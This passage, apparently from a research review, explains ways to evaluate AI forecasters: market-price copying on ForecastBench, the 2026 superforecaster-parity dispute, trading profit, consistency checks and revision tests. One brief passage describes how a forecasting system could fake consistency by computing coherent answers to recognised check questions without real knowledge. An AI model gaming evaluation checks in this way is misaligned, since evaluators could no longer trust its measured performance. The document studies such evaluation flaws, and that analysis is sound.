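Language models have copied market prices on ForecastBench, whose organizers include a market price in the prompts for the main leaderboard. In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the most accurate language model on market questions. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It gave exactly the same number on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point. Several other models also copied the prices. Bastani and colleagues concluded that copying works because markets are accurate, but that it reveals little about a model's own ability. Looking up current prices would have worked better, because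 the prices in the prompts were usually about ten days old when forecasts were due.

A high correlation alone doesn't prove copying, since a good independent forecaster would often agree with a good market. Giving a model the same questions with and without the price provides clearer evidence. Vaticinus Research compared 46 such pairs, covering 17 base models. Every base model's forecasts moved closer to the price when the model saw it, and every model's Brier score improved, typically by 0.033. The forecasts added close to zero information beyond the price, whether or not the model had seen it.

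Dominus made a similar comparison with the Brier Index, a scale on which higher is better and answering 50% to every question scores 50. ForecastBench's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments made their forecasts less accurate than the price alone.

Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the due-date price, and that none demonstrably beat it after correction. This comparison is somewhat harsh, because the prompts contained the older price. But even among the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 did no better than a forecaster that copied the older price.

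The two entries that came closest to beating the market were the Cassi AI system, better than the price by 0.022, and the superforecasters' median forecast, better by 0.017. Both pass an ordinary significance test (*p* = 0.004 and 0.017). Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction for 527 tests because other people had named them before the analysis. This argument is less convincing for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute had named because it ranked first on the same market questions. Its selection was therefore not independent of the result.

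An evaluator should report the typical size of a forecaster's disagreements with the market alongside the slope, to detect copying. A forecaster with a perfect slope of 1 who always stays within half a percentage point of the market price can improve on the price's expected Brier score by at most 0.000025.

### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

Copying was one of the issues in a public dispute in July 2026, after the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. Its tests could not distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters (*p* = 0.41 for Cassi, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind). AI systems had already matched superforecasters in May on questions generated from datasets. The institute gave extra weight to Cassi's rank on market questions because these often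 require judgment about novel events, while dataset questions reward looking up data and calculating base rates.

With a *p*-value of 0.41, the data are compatible with equal accuracy but may also be compatible with a sizable difference. The institute acknowledged that many confidence intervals were wide enough to overlap substantially.

The company Good Judgment replied a week later in *Not So Fast*. It objected mainly that the human forecasts came from one exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked mostly alone and made few updates. They normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts, and teams outperformed individuals in randomized experiments by the Good Judgment Project. The company also disputed that market questions were a special test of judgment, because databases can settle some of them, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.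 It added that the institute had not examined whether the leading systems were forecasting independently or just combining market prices.

Good Judgment supported the last point with a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions. The AI system only matched the market, and its written explanations showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market gave it a chance in the low 90s. The cut happened, but this is weak evidence that the superforecasters were more skilled than the market. Moving from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.0064 when the event happens, and an overconfident forecaster would make the same move.

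The age of the human forecasts is a serious problem. Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* notes that the original superforecasters and the newest models had no questions in common, so any comparison between them depends entirely on the difficulty adjustment.

The copying objection applies to the superforecasters too. Dominus points out that they also saw a market price on every market question, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." It is fairer to compare how much each side improved on the market price. Cassi's advantage was 0.022 and the superforecasters' was 0.017, but these estimates are too uncertain to show which side did better.

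Live contests avoid the problem of old human forecasts. Metaculus runs seasonal contests between its professional forecasters and AI bots. Good Judgment cited the professionals' large leads in these contests, but the lead had nearly vanished by the summer of 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is well within the range of chance. They had won by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four professionals still ranked above every individual bot in the summer contest.

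De Neufville (2026), who works with one of the competing companies, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August 2026. In November, Alexander (2026) concluded in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. AI does seem to be at least roughly on par with top humans on short-term questions. But two forecasters can be equally accurate because both stay close to the same market price, so parity is poor evidence that either knows more than the market.

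### Trading profit as a measure of skill

If a forecaster knows more than the market, trading on the forecasts should make money. Trading profit is therefore another possible measure, and in one respect it detects information better than the Brier score does. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an event with a true chance of 60% and a market price of 50%. A forecaster who says 90% has a Brier score 0.08 worse than the market's on average, but still makes an average profit by paying 50 cents for a contract worth 60 cents.

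The slope in this example is 0.25, because the price is wrong by ten points and the forecaster disagrees by 40. Someone who buys 2(*p* − *q*) contracts, or sells when this number is negative, has an expected profit of

2*b*(*p* − *q*)² = (2*b* − 1)(*p* − *q*)² + (*p* − *q*)²

if trading is free and doesn't move the price. The first term on the right is the gain in Brier score over the price, and the second depends only on the size of the disagreement. Profit is therefore positive for any slope above 0, while the score beats the market only for slopes above 0.5. Gu and colleagues derive a general version for any proper scoring rule, which also subtracts the cost of pushing the price against oneself while trading.

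*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) points out that actual profits depend not only on forecasting accuracy but also on the timing of trades, the size of bets and the trader's appetite for risk.

In *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), returns from the same set of AI forecasts varied widely with the trading rule. Equal bets on 58 questions lost 10.7%, and bets proportional to the forecasts' disagreement with the market lost 55.5%. A system that chose 42 of the questions and varied its bets in a more complicated way made 15.9%. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than always saying 50%, so the profit is poor evidence that the forecaster was good. With only 42 trades, luck could also have played a large part.

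Accurate forecasters can also lose money. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, GPT-5 had a slightly better Brier score than the market, 0.184 against 0.187, but betting on its forecasts returned 94 cents per dollar. The betting rule was to stake a dollar on every market, however little the forecast differed from the market price. Among the five models the paper highlights, Grok 4 ranked second by Brier score and fourth by return.

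With more than two possible outcomes, a better forecaster can even pick a bad bet. In another example from Gu and colleagues, the market gives three outcomes probabilities of 10%, 89% and 1%, while the forecaster gives them 61%, 39% and 0%. The true chances are 5%, 10% and 85%. The forecaster is more accurate overall because the market is far off on the second outcome. But the forecaster's probability is higher than the market's only for the first outcome, and betting on it means paying ten cents for a contract worth five.

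Results also vary between exchanges. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a 57-day experiment in which six language models trading real money lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi but an average of 1.1% on Polymarket. Exchanges can also price the same event differently. In the weeks before the 2024 US presidential election, Polymarket's price for a Trump victory averaged 59.5%, 2.4 points higher than Kalshi's, according to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026). At those prices, a forecaster who put Trump's chance at 58% would have bet on him on Kalshi and against him on Polymarket.

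Nechepurenko and Shuvalov avoid these complications by scoring forecasts directly against the market price, without trading. They calculate that about 350 resolved forecasts give an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.02 in Brier score. Detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many.

Large profits can also come from luck or from trading skills that have little to do with forecasting. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) examined Polymarket contracts on the same event with different deadlines, and split profits into those from predicting whether the event would happen and those from predicting when. Among 13,241 accounts with enough trades, an estimated 1.4% to 3.8% had real skill at predicting when, and almost none had real skill at predicting whether. Among the more active accounts, those with significant timing profits did 62% of their trading volume by posting offers and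 waiting for someone to accept them, compared with 36% for the rest. Part of their income may therefore have been a reward for being available to trade.

The same difficulties apply to the forecasting company whose founder told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi. If prices were fair, a bettor who added no more money would have at most about a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing this with any strategy. Luck would therefore be an unlikely explanation if the account had been chosen in advance, but people hear about this one because it succeeded. Even if the profit came from skill, the AI may have just reacted to news faster than other traders, which would be little evidence of how well it forecasts events years away.

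## Checking that forecasts agree with one another

The measures described so far compare a forecaster with a market or a crowd, and many long-range questions about AI have neither. A consistency check needs only the forecaster's own answers. It tests whether their probabilities for logically related questions obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that the US government will require licenses for advanced AI models before 2030, and a 60% chance that it won't. The two chances should add up to 100%, so at least one is wrong, and an evaluator can tell without waiting until 2030.

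### Why contradictions cost accuracy

Statisticians call a set of probabilities coherent if it obeys the laws of probability. Anyone can exploit an incoherent forecaster who will bet at their stated probabilities. In the example, the forecaster would pay 50 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the US requires licenses, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Someone who sells the forecaster both contracts collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a profit a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) turns this result into a test for AI systems.

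Incoherent forecasters also lose accuracy, even if they never bet. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that for every incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set gets a better total score whatever happens. A coherent set has no such rival. The result holds for the Brier score and every other continuous proper scoring rule. In the licensing example, 45% and 55% always beat 50% and 60%:

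| Forecasts | Total Brier score if the US requires licenses | Total if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 0.610 | 0.410 |
| 45% and 55% | 0.605 | 0.405 |

The proof has a simple geometric form for the Brier score. The two forecasts are the coordinates of a point, the possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts lie on the line between them. The total Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast point to the actual outcome. Moving an incoherent point to the nearest point on the line brings it closer to both outcomes, so the score falls whichever one occurs. It falls by at least the square of the distance moved, which here is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. With more questions, the line becomes a solid shape with the possible outcomes at its corners, and the same argument works. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper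 Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the theorem to scoring rules that don't add up the scores on separate questions.

The theorem compares an incoherent forecaster only with a corrected version of the same forecasts, so it doesn't show that coherent forecasters are better than incoherent ones. It also applies to the total score, not to the score on each question. If the US does require licenses, changing the first forecast from 50% to 45% makes that forecast worse.

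Using consistency to measure skill therefore assumes that forecasters who contradict themselves also tend to make other errors. Suppose the true chance of a licensing requirement is 30%. The forecaster's direct answer of 50% is 20 points too high, and the 40% implied by their other answer is 10 points too high. A consistency check detects the 10-point difference between the two answers but not the 10 points of error they share.

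### Ten checks

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested AI systems with ten checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Paleka also led the backtesting work described earlier. In the table, F(A) is the probability the forecaster gives to event A.

| Check | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Negation | F(A) + F(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | F(A) = F(A in other words) |
| Consequence | F(A) ≤ F(B) if A implies B |
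| And | F(A and B) is at most the smaller of F(A) and F(B), and at least F(A) + F(B) − 1 |
| Or | F(A or B) is at least the larger of F(A) and F(B), and at most F(A) + F(B) |
| And-or | F(A) + F(B) = F(A or B) + F(A and B) |
| But | F(A or B) = F(A) + F(B but not A) |
| Conditional | F(A) × F(B given A) = F(A and B) |
| Chained conditional | F(A) × F(B given A) × F(C given A and B) = F(A and B and C) |
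| Expected evidence | F(A) = F(A given B) × F(B) + F(A given not B) × (1 − F(B)) |

For the paraphrase check, an evaluator might ask "Will an AI system win a Nobel Prize before 2040?" and "Before 2040, will a Nobel Prize go to an AI system?" The answers should be the same.

The consequence check is useful for questions that differ only in their deadlines. A disaster that happens before 2030 also happens before 2035, so a forecaster who gives a 20% chance to the earlier deadline can't consistently give 15% to the later one.

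Paleka and colleagues illustrate the "and" check by asking whether the United States will pass a federal law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028, and whether Canada will adopt a nationwide AI policy by then. If a forecaster gives these events 30% and 60%, the chance of both can be anything from 0% to 30%. If the forecasts are 80% and 70%, the chance of both must be between 50% and 70%.

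The conditional check is stricter because it allows only one answer. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the US will require licenses for AI models, and a 50% chance that the EU will do so if the US does. Their estimate of the chance that both will require licenses must then be 10%. The chained version applies the same rule to three events. A forecaster might estimate the chance that someone builds a very powerful AI system, the chance that it escapes human control if built, and the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it escapes. The product of these estimates should match their direct estimate of the chance that all three happen.

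### Generating the questions and measuring violations

Paleka and colleagues started with 242 questions from Manifold and Metaculus and 1,000 that a language model had written from news reports. All resolved between May and August 2024, after the tested models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote the related questions.

Combining questions at random produces strange questions, such as whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030 given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows 40% by 2040. To avoid this, the researchers had a language model rate how relevant the questions in each pair were to each other, and kept the highest-rated pairs. They also used a language model to reject sets of questions that didn't have the intended logical relationship, because a badly written negation can make a careful forecaster appear inconsistent. Each AI system answered every question in a separate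 request, so it couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

The researchers also needed a way to measure the size of a contradiction. A simple Dutch book doesn't provide one, because if prices never change, a trader can repeat the same bets and make unlimited profit from even a tiny contradiction. The paper's arbitrage metric instead uses an imaginary market maker whose prices move as people trade. A trader who moves a contract's price from *a* to *b* earns ln *b* − ln *a* if the event happens and ln(1 − *b*) − ln(1 − *a*) if it doesn't. The violation *V* is the largest profit the trader can guarantee by moving the forecaster's probabilities to coherent values. For the negation check, it is

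*V* = −2 ln[√(F(A)(1 − F(not A))) + √((1 − F(A))F(not A))]

For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, this gives

*V* = −2 ln(√0.20 + √0.30) = −2 ln(0.9949) ≈ 0.010

The trader makes this profit by moving the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the violation is at least 0.01, so the licensing forecasts in the example narrowly fail. They allow smaller violations because even a good forecaster's answers vary slightly from one attempt to the next.

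The metric is more sensitive to contradictions near 0% and 100%. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe but a 96% chance of no catastrophe, which implies a 4% risk. The violation is again about 0.01, although the two risk estimates differ by only three points instead of ten. The metric therefore suits rare events better than the Brier score, which barely distinguishes a 1% forecast from a 4% one.

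The paper's other measure, the frequentist metric, asks whether random error could explain a contradiction. Imagine a forecaster who simulates the future 400 times and reports how often each event happens. Their answers would vary slightly by chance, so the probabilities of an event and its negation wouldn't always add up to exactly 1. For the negation check, the metric is

*v* = |F(A) + F(not A) − 1| / √(F(A)(1 − F(A)) + F(not A)(1 − F(not A)) + 0.001)

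The 0.001 prevents division by zero when the forecaster is certain. A check fails if *v* exceeds 0.129, which would happen only about 1% of the time for the imaginary forecaster. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a *v* of 0.143 and fail, while 0.5 and 0.59 give 0.128 and pass.

### Do consistent forecasters make better forecasts?

Paleka and colleagues compared the size of these violations with Brier scores across AI forecasters. A positive correlation in the table means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

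| Check | Arbitrage, platform questions | Arbitrage, news questions | Frequentist, platform questions | Frequentist, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
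| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The two conditional checks were the most reliable, with correlations of at least 0.69 on both sets of questions and under both metrics. The negation check was reasonably reliable on platform questions, but on news questions the systems that passed it more often were, if anything, less accurate.

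One possible reason is that some checks are easy to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks. The three they fail, the "but" check and the two conditional checks, had the highest arbitrage correlations on news questions. For example, the conditional check requires the chance of both events to be 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, so an answer of 50% gives a violation of about 0.07, seven times the threshold. Systems that hedge toward 50% may therefore score well on the easier checks while being inaccurate. This explanation fits the platform questions less well, where the "but" check had an arbitrage correlation of only 0.20.

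The researchers tested only 15 forecasters and excluded at least one from these correlations because its Brier score was worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. All 15 were built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and many were the same model with and without an instruction to reason before answering. Even with 14 unrelated forecasters, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.92 would run from about 0.76 to 0.97, and the interval for −0.36 from about −0.75 to 0.21. The 0.92 is also the highest of ten results on those questions, so luck probably inflated it. The 0.71 on news questions is a better guide to how well the conditional check would work elsewhere.

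Excluding forecasters that did worse than chance made the test harder to pass. Very weak models tend to be both inconsistent and inaccurate, so including them would have raised the correlations. But an evaluator can't exclude these forecasters while the questions are still open, because identifying them requires knowing the outcomes.

Consistency and accuracy may also be correlated simply because more capable models are better at both. Paleka and colleagues compared Brier scores with errors on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The correlations were 0.55 on platform questions and 0.38 on news questions, lower than those between Brier scores and the ten consistency checks combined. Consistency therefore seems to predict accuracy somewhat better than MMLU does, although the difference is uncertain with so few models.

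### Results from newer models

Models from 2024 often contradicted themselves. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of negation checks and 41% of conditional checks on platform questions.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on forecasts of stock returns. Each model saw a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days, then answered 14 separate questions about the next day's return, such as whether it would be a small rise, a small fall or either. In one example, a model gave 40% to a small fall and 38% to a small rise, but 82% to either. The researchers used all 14 answers together to calculate the largest profit per dollar staked that someone could guarantee.

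This profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two measures ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The difference between two models was statistically significant in 101 of 105 pairs for consistency, but in only 32 for the Brier score.

The correlation may be too high because some of the models finished training after the test period, and memorizing the outcomes would make their forecasts both accurate and consistent. The test also covers only one narrow kind of question.

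How an evaluator asks the questions affects the results. When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions in one request, its contradictions almost disappeared. Adding irrelevant remarks, such as a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made the contradictions worse. A ranking is therefore fair only if every system is asked in the same format.

Some checks have become too easy to tell the best models apart. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven frontier models records from which they had to infer a hidden variable. Almost every model passed simple checks, such as whether probabilities add up to 100%. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* likewise found that most models correctly handled markets on mutually exclusive events and markets where one event implied another. Potash also tested a more general form of the expected evidence check, on which GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent.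 Their answers were off by an average of 0.08 and 0.12 in log-odds, respectively, or about two and three percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Longer reasoning didn't predict consistency. The most consistent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while three less consistent ones used 4,400 to 7,200.

Models seem to be less consistent when they research each question separately. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and asked it ForecastBench questions and related questions written by another model. Its probabilities for an event and its negation typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%. When several outcomes covered every possibility, their total was typically off by about 47 points. The researchers checked 150 of the sets of related questions by hand and found no errors,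 so badly written questions are unlikely to explain this. A search for evidence that something will happen may find different articles from a search for evidence that it won't.

### Making forecasts consistent

If consistency caused accuracy, removing contradictions should improve forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tested this with ArbitrageForecaster, a program that asks a model a question and one or more related questions. It replaces the answers with the consistent values that the arbitrage metric finds, then returns the corrected answer to the original question. It can also repeat the process on its corrected forecasts.

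The researchers found no reliable improvement in accuracy overall. On news questions, correcting GPT-4o mini's answers with the negation check worsened its Brier score from 0.185 to 0.204, and after four rounds the score was still 0.201. Negation violations shrank from 0.036 to 0.004, but violations of the conditional check roughly doubled. Correcting with the paraphrase check improved the Brier score to about 0.175, and correcting with expected evidence improved it to about 0.172.

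This is consistent with the theorem of Predd and colleagues, which guarantees a better total score over all the related questions. ArbitrageForecaster returns only one of the corrected answers, and that answer can get worse if the related one was less accurate. Yuan and colleagues found a difference in accuracy between related questions in GPT-5.1, whose Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and a worse 0.176 on their negations. A coherent forecaster would get the same score on both. Correcting a good answer with a worse one may also explain why the negation check hurt GPT-4o mini.

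In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The smallest correction that makes the forecasts consistent sets both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. But if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the correction makes it wrong.

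Their own method uses the reasoning behind each forecast to decide which to change. They trained a small language model to read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for a group of about seven related questions, then revise the probabilities. The training rewarded accuracy and consistency. They tested it and several alternatives on 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. The table shows how much each method changed the original Brier score and the violations on questions whose probabilities should add up to 100%. Negative numbers are improvements.

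| Method | Brier score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| Full method without the reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Full method without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 answers | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest correction that removes every contradiction | −2.8% | −100% |
| Asking GPT-5.1 to remove the contradictions | +4.0% | −100% |

The gain in accuracy seems to have come largely from combining more reasoning about each event. Just averaging repeated answers to the same question achieved much of it, and the remaining difference from the full method could be due to chance. Removing the reward for consistency left accuracy essentially unchanged, so the reward didn't cause the gain.

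If these six methods were ranked by consistency, the last two would tie for first, although the last made the original forecasts less accurate. When developers aim directly for consistency, it is therefore a poor guide to accuracy.

Training for accuracy can still improve consistency. In the table, the version without a reward for consistency removed about half of the violations. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 50,000 questions generated from news articles, rewarding it only for correct answers and well-judged probabilities. The model became more accurate, and its forecasts on long-term questions became more consistent.

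### Consistent but wrong

Forecasts can be perfectly consistent with one another and still be wrong by any amount. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. If one person is certain that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050 and another is certain that it won't, both can pass all ten checks, even though at least one of them is badly wrong.

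A forecaster can also pass these checks without improving its forecasts. A program that recognizes a question as the negation of an earlier one can subtract its earlier answer from 100%. Paleka and colleagues suggest making this harder by having another AI system look for checks that the forecaster is likely to fail. The conditional checks are also harder to fake than negation, because several answers have to fit together. But a system that has seen the related questions can always work out a coherent set of answers, even if it knows nothing about the subject.

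Failing a consistency check is more informative than passing one, because large contradictions prove that some of the forecasts are wrong. These checks are therefore more useful for identifying careless forecasters than for choosing among careful ones.

### Testing people for coherence

Researchers have also used coherence to assess human forecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe coherence scores, which measure how far a person's forecasts are from a coherent set, and cite work on them from 2013 and 2019. They classify these scores as behavioral measures, along with how often people log in or update their forecasts. As a group, behavioral measures tend to be less closely related to skill than measures based on outcomes or on comparison with peers, but more closely related to it than psychological tests or expertise. This ranking covers whole categories, so it is only weak evidence about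 coherence scores.

Consistency is harder to test in people than in language models. A model can answer each question in a new session, with no memory of the others, but a person who remembers giving an event a 30% chance can easily give its negation 70%. An evaluator can wait a few weeks between the questions, but then a difference may reflect new information instead of a contradiction, so the evaluator also needs to test how people revise their forecasts.

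### Questions that resolve by 2028

Consistency checks work at any horizon because they don't depend on outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar also asked about a stock's return on a single day two, five and ten years ahead. The guaranteed profit was between 0.7 and 0.8 cents per dollar at all three horizons, about four times the profit for GPT-OSS-120B's next-day forecasts. Nobody yet knows whether more consistent forecasts on these questions are also more accurate.

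Paleka and colleagues built a long-horizon benchmark for this purpose. They used GPT-4o to write 900 questions from the perspective of October 2024, all due to resolve by January 2028. Examples include whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union and whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% a year for three years in a row. The researchers used these questions to create 300 sets of related questions for each of the ten checks.

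When instructed to reason before answering, GPT-4o failed 49% of the negation checks, 37% of the paraphrase checks and 66% of the conditional checks, but only 7% of the consequence checks. A model can't learn the answers from seeing the benchmark during training, because they don't exist yet. A developer could still train a system to answer these particular questions consistently, so the researchers suggest keeping some questions secret in future versions.

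When the questions resolve, evaluators can check whether the systems with more consistent forecasts were also more accurate over about three years. This will require forecasts from many systems, recorded well before the outcomes are known.

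## Checking how a forecaster revises over time

When a forecaster answers the same question every month, an evaluator can also check the revisions. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that the EU will ban a certain use of AI before 2035, but expects to say 50% next month. If they already expect the evidence to point to 50%, they should say 50% today. They may still revise next month, but today they shouldn't expect the revision to be up or down on average.

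Given everything known today, a rational forecaster's expected value for the next forecast, *p*′, equals today's forecast, *p*. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The expected evidence check in the previous section applies the same rule to a single piece of news.

### Nordhaus's test of economic forecasts

Economists used this idea before anyone ran large forecasting tournaments. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster makes it. Past forecasts are part of that information, so an efficient forecaster's revisions should be uncorrelated with their earlier revisions. Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 tests. Forecasters who had just raised a forecast tended to raise it again, which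 suggests they absorbed news too slowly.

The test needs a series of forecasts of the same event, such as monthly forecasts of growth in a particular year. Each event may supply only a few revisions, so *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) pools revisions across events to make the test more powerful.

### Movement and uncertainty

A second test, for probabilities, also uses the size of each revision. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) compares movement with the fall in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of a forecaster's squared revisions. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

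The proof starts with a single revision from *p* to *p*′. Its movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*p*′ − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *p*′(1 − *p*′)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′)

The forecaster knows 2*p* − 1 before revising, and *p* − *p*′ averages zero because the revision has no predictable direction. The whole expression therefore averages zero. Summing it over successive revisions gives the result for any longer period.

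Suppose a forecaster watches two coin tosses and gives the probability that both will land heads:

| Tosses | Forecasts | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |

The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

Suppose a forecaster has answered the same 200 questions about 2040 every month for a year. The evaluator can add up the squared revisions and compare the sum with the total fall in uncertainty between the first month and the last. Both quantities depend only on the forecasts, so the evaluator doesn't need to know any outcomes.

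The right side of the equation also shows that excess movement means forecasts tend to drift back toward 50%, as when a forecaster overreacts to news and later moves back. If there is too little movement, forecasts tend to drift away from 50%, as when a forecaster takes in evidence too slowly. Revisions from exactly 50% contribute nothing, so the test would miss a forecaster who starts every question at 50% and predictably moves to 75%.

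### Why one series proves little

Suppose a forecaster says 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 in successive months. Each of the four revisions is 0.1, so the movement, which is the sum of their squares, is 0.04. Uncertainty is 0.25 at both the start and the end, so the forecaster seems to have changed their mind four times without learning anything.

A rational forecaster can produce a similar series. In an example from Augenblick and Rabin, two politicians take turns speaking, and each has a 25% chance per turn of making a gaffe that loses the election. The first politician's chance of winning is 3/7 before their own turn and 4/7 before their opponent's. There is a 42% chance that neither makes a gaffe in the first three turns, in which case a rational observer's forecasts go 3/7, 4/7, 3/7, 4/7. In the other cases, a gaffe settles the election and uncertainty falls to zero. Movement and the fall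 in uncertainty are equal only when the evaluator averages over all these cases.

A single series is suspicious only if its movement is far above 0.04. For a question that starts at 50% and eventually resolves, expected movement is 0.25, including the final jump to the outcome. Movement is never negative, so it can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time; otherwise the average would be above 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin prove a tighter limit of about 2.07 for the same 5% frequency, and their numerical work suggests that the true limit is near 1.31. The forecaster in the example would need 131 ten-point revisions to reach 1.31.

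Little or no movement in a single series isn't suspicious, because some questions rarely produce news. The evaluator therefore has to pool many series and test whether their average excess movement differs from zero. Augenblick and Rabin recommend doing this only if the total movement is at least 3, because the usual statistical approximations can fail below that.

### Excess volatility in the Good Judgment Project

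Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 forecasts by 3,408 people in the Good Judgment Project. Movement was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty when they counted each outcome as a final revision, and 32% greater when they left outcomes out, so the forecasters revised too much on average. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came closer to the rational standard, with about 5% too much movement across 286,257 sporting events.

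Excess movement also appears to be a stable habit. The correlation between people's scores in the first and second halves of a year was 0.23, and it was 0.71 among people who made more forecasts than average.

Atanasov and Himmelstein tested whether this habit is related to accuracy among the 515 project forecasters described earlier. Excess volatility, their name for excess movement, correlated with error at 0.40 on the same questions and 0.30 on other questions. The first correlation is partly a result of how they calculated volatility. They counted the outcome as a final revision, so a bad last forecast raised the volatility score. The second correlation avoids that problem, but its volatility scores still used outcomes, so it is only indirect evidence for a version of the measure that could be computed before resolution.

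People who revised their forecasts too little were not less accurate. When Atanasov and Himmelstein counted too little movement as an error, just as they did too much, the correlation with accuracy on other questions fell from 0.30 to 0.23. Excess volatility also did not improve a statistical model that already included past accuracy and several other measures.

### Small, frequent updates

Two simpler measures of revision, neither of which uses outcomes, had somewhat stronger links to accuracy. The average size of a forecaster's updates correlated with error on other questions at 0.45, so people who moved in small steps tended to be more accurate. The number of updates per question correlated with error at −0.32, so people who updated often also tended to be more accurate. How often people updated was extremely stable, correlating at 0.98 between the two halves of their questions.

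A rational forecaster may still revise in large steps. If a court unexpectedly strikes down a law, a forecaster who gave the law a 70% chance of surviving the year should drop to nearly 0% at once. The movement result fixes the expected total of squared revisions, but not their number. One 40-point revision and sixteen 10-point revisions both have a movement of 0.16, and which pattern is right depends on how the news arrives.

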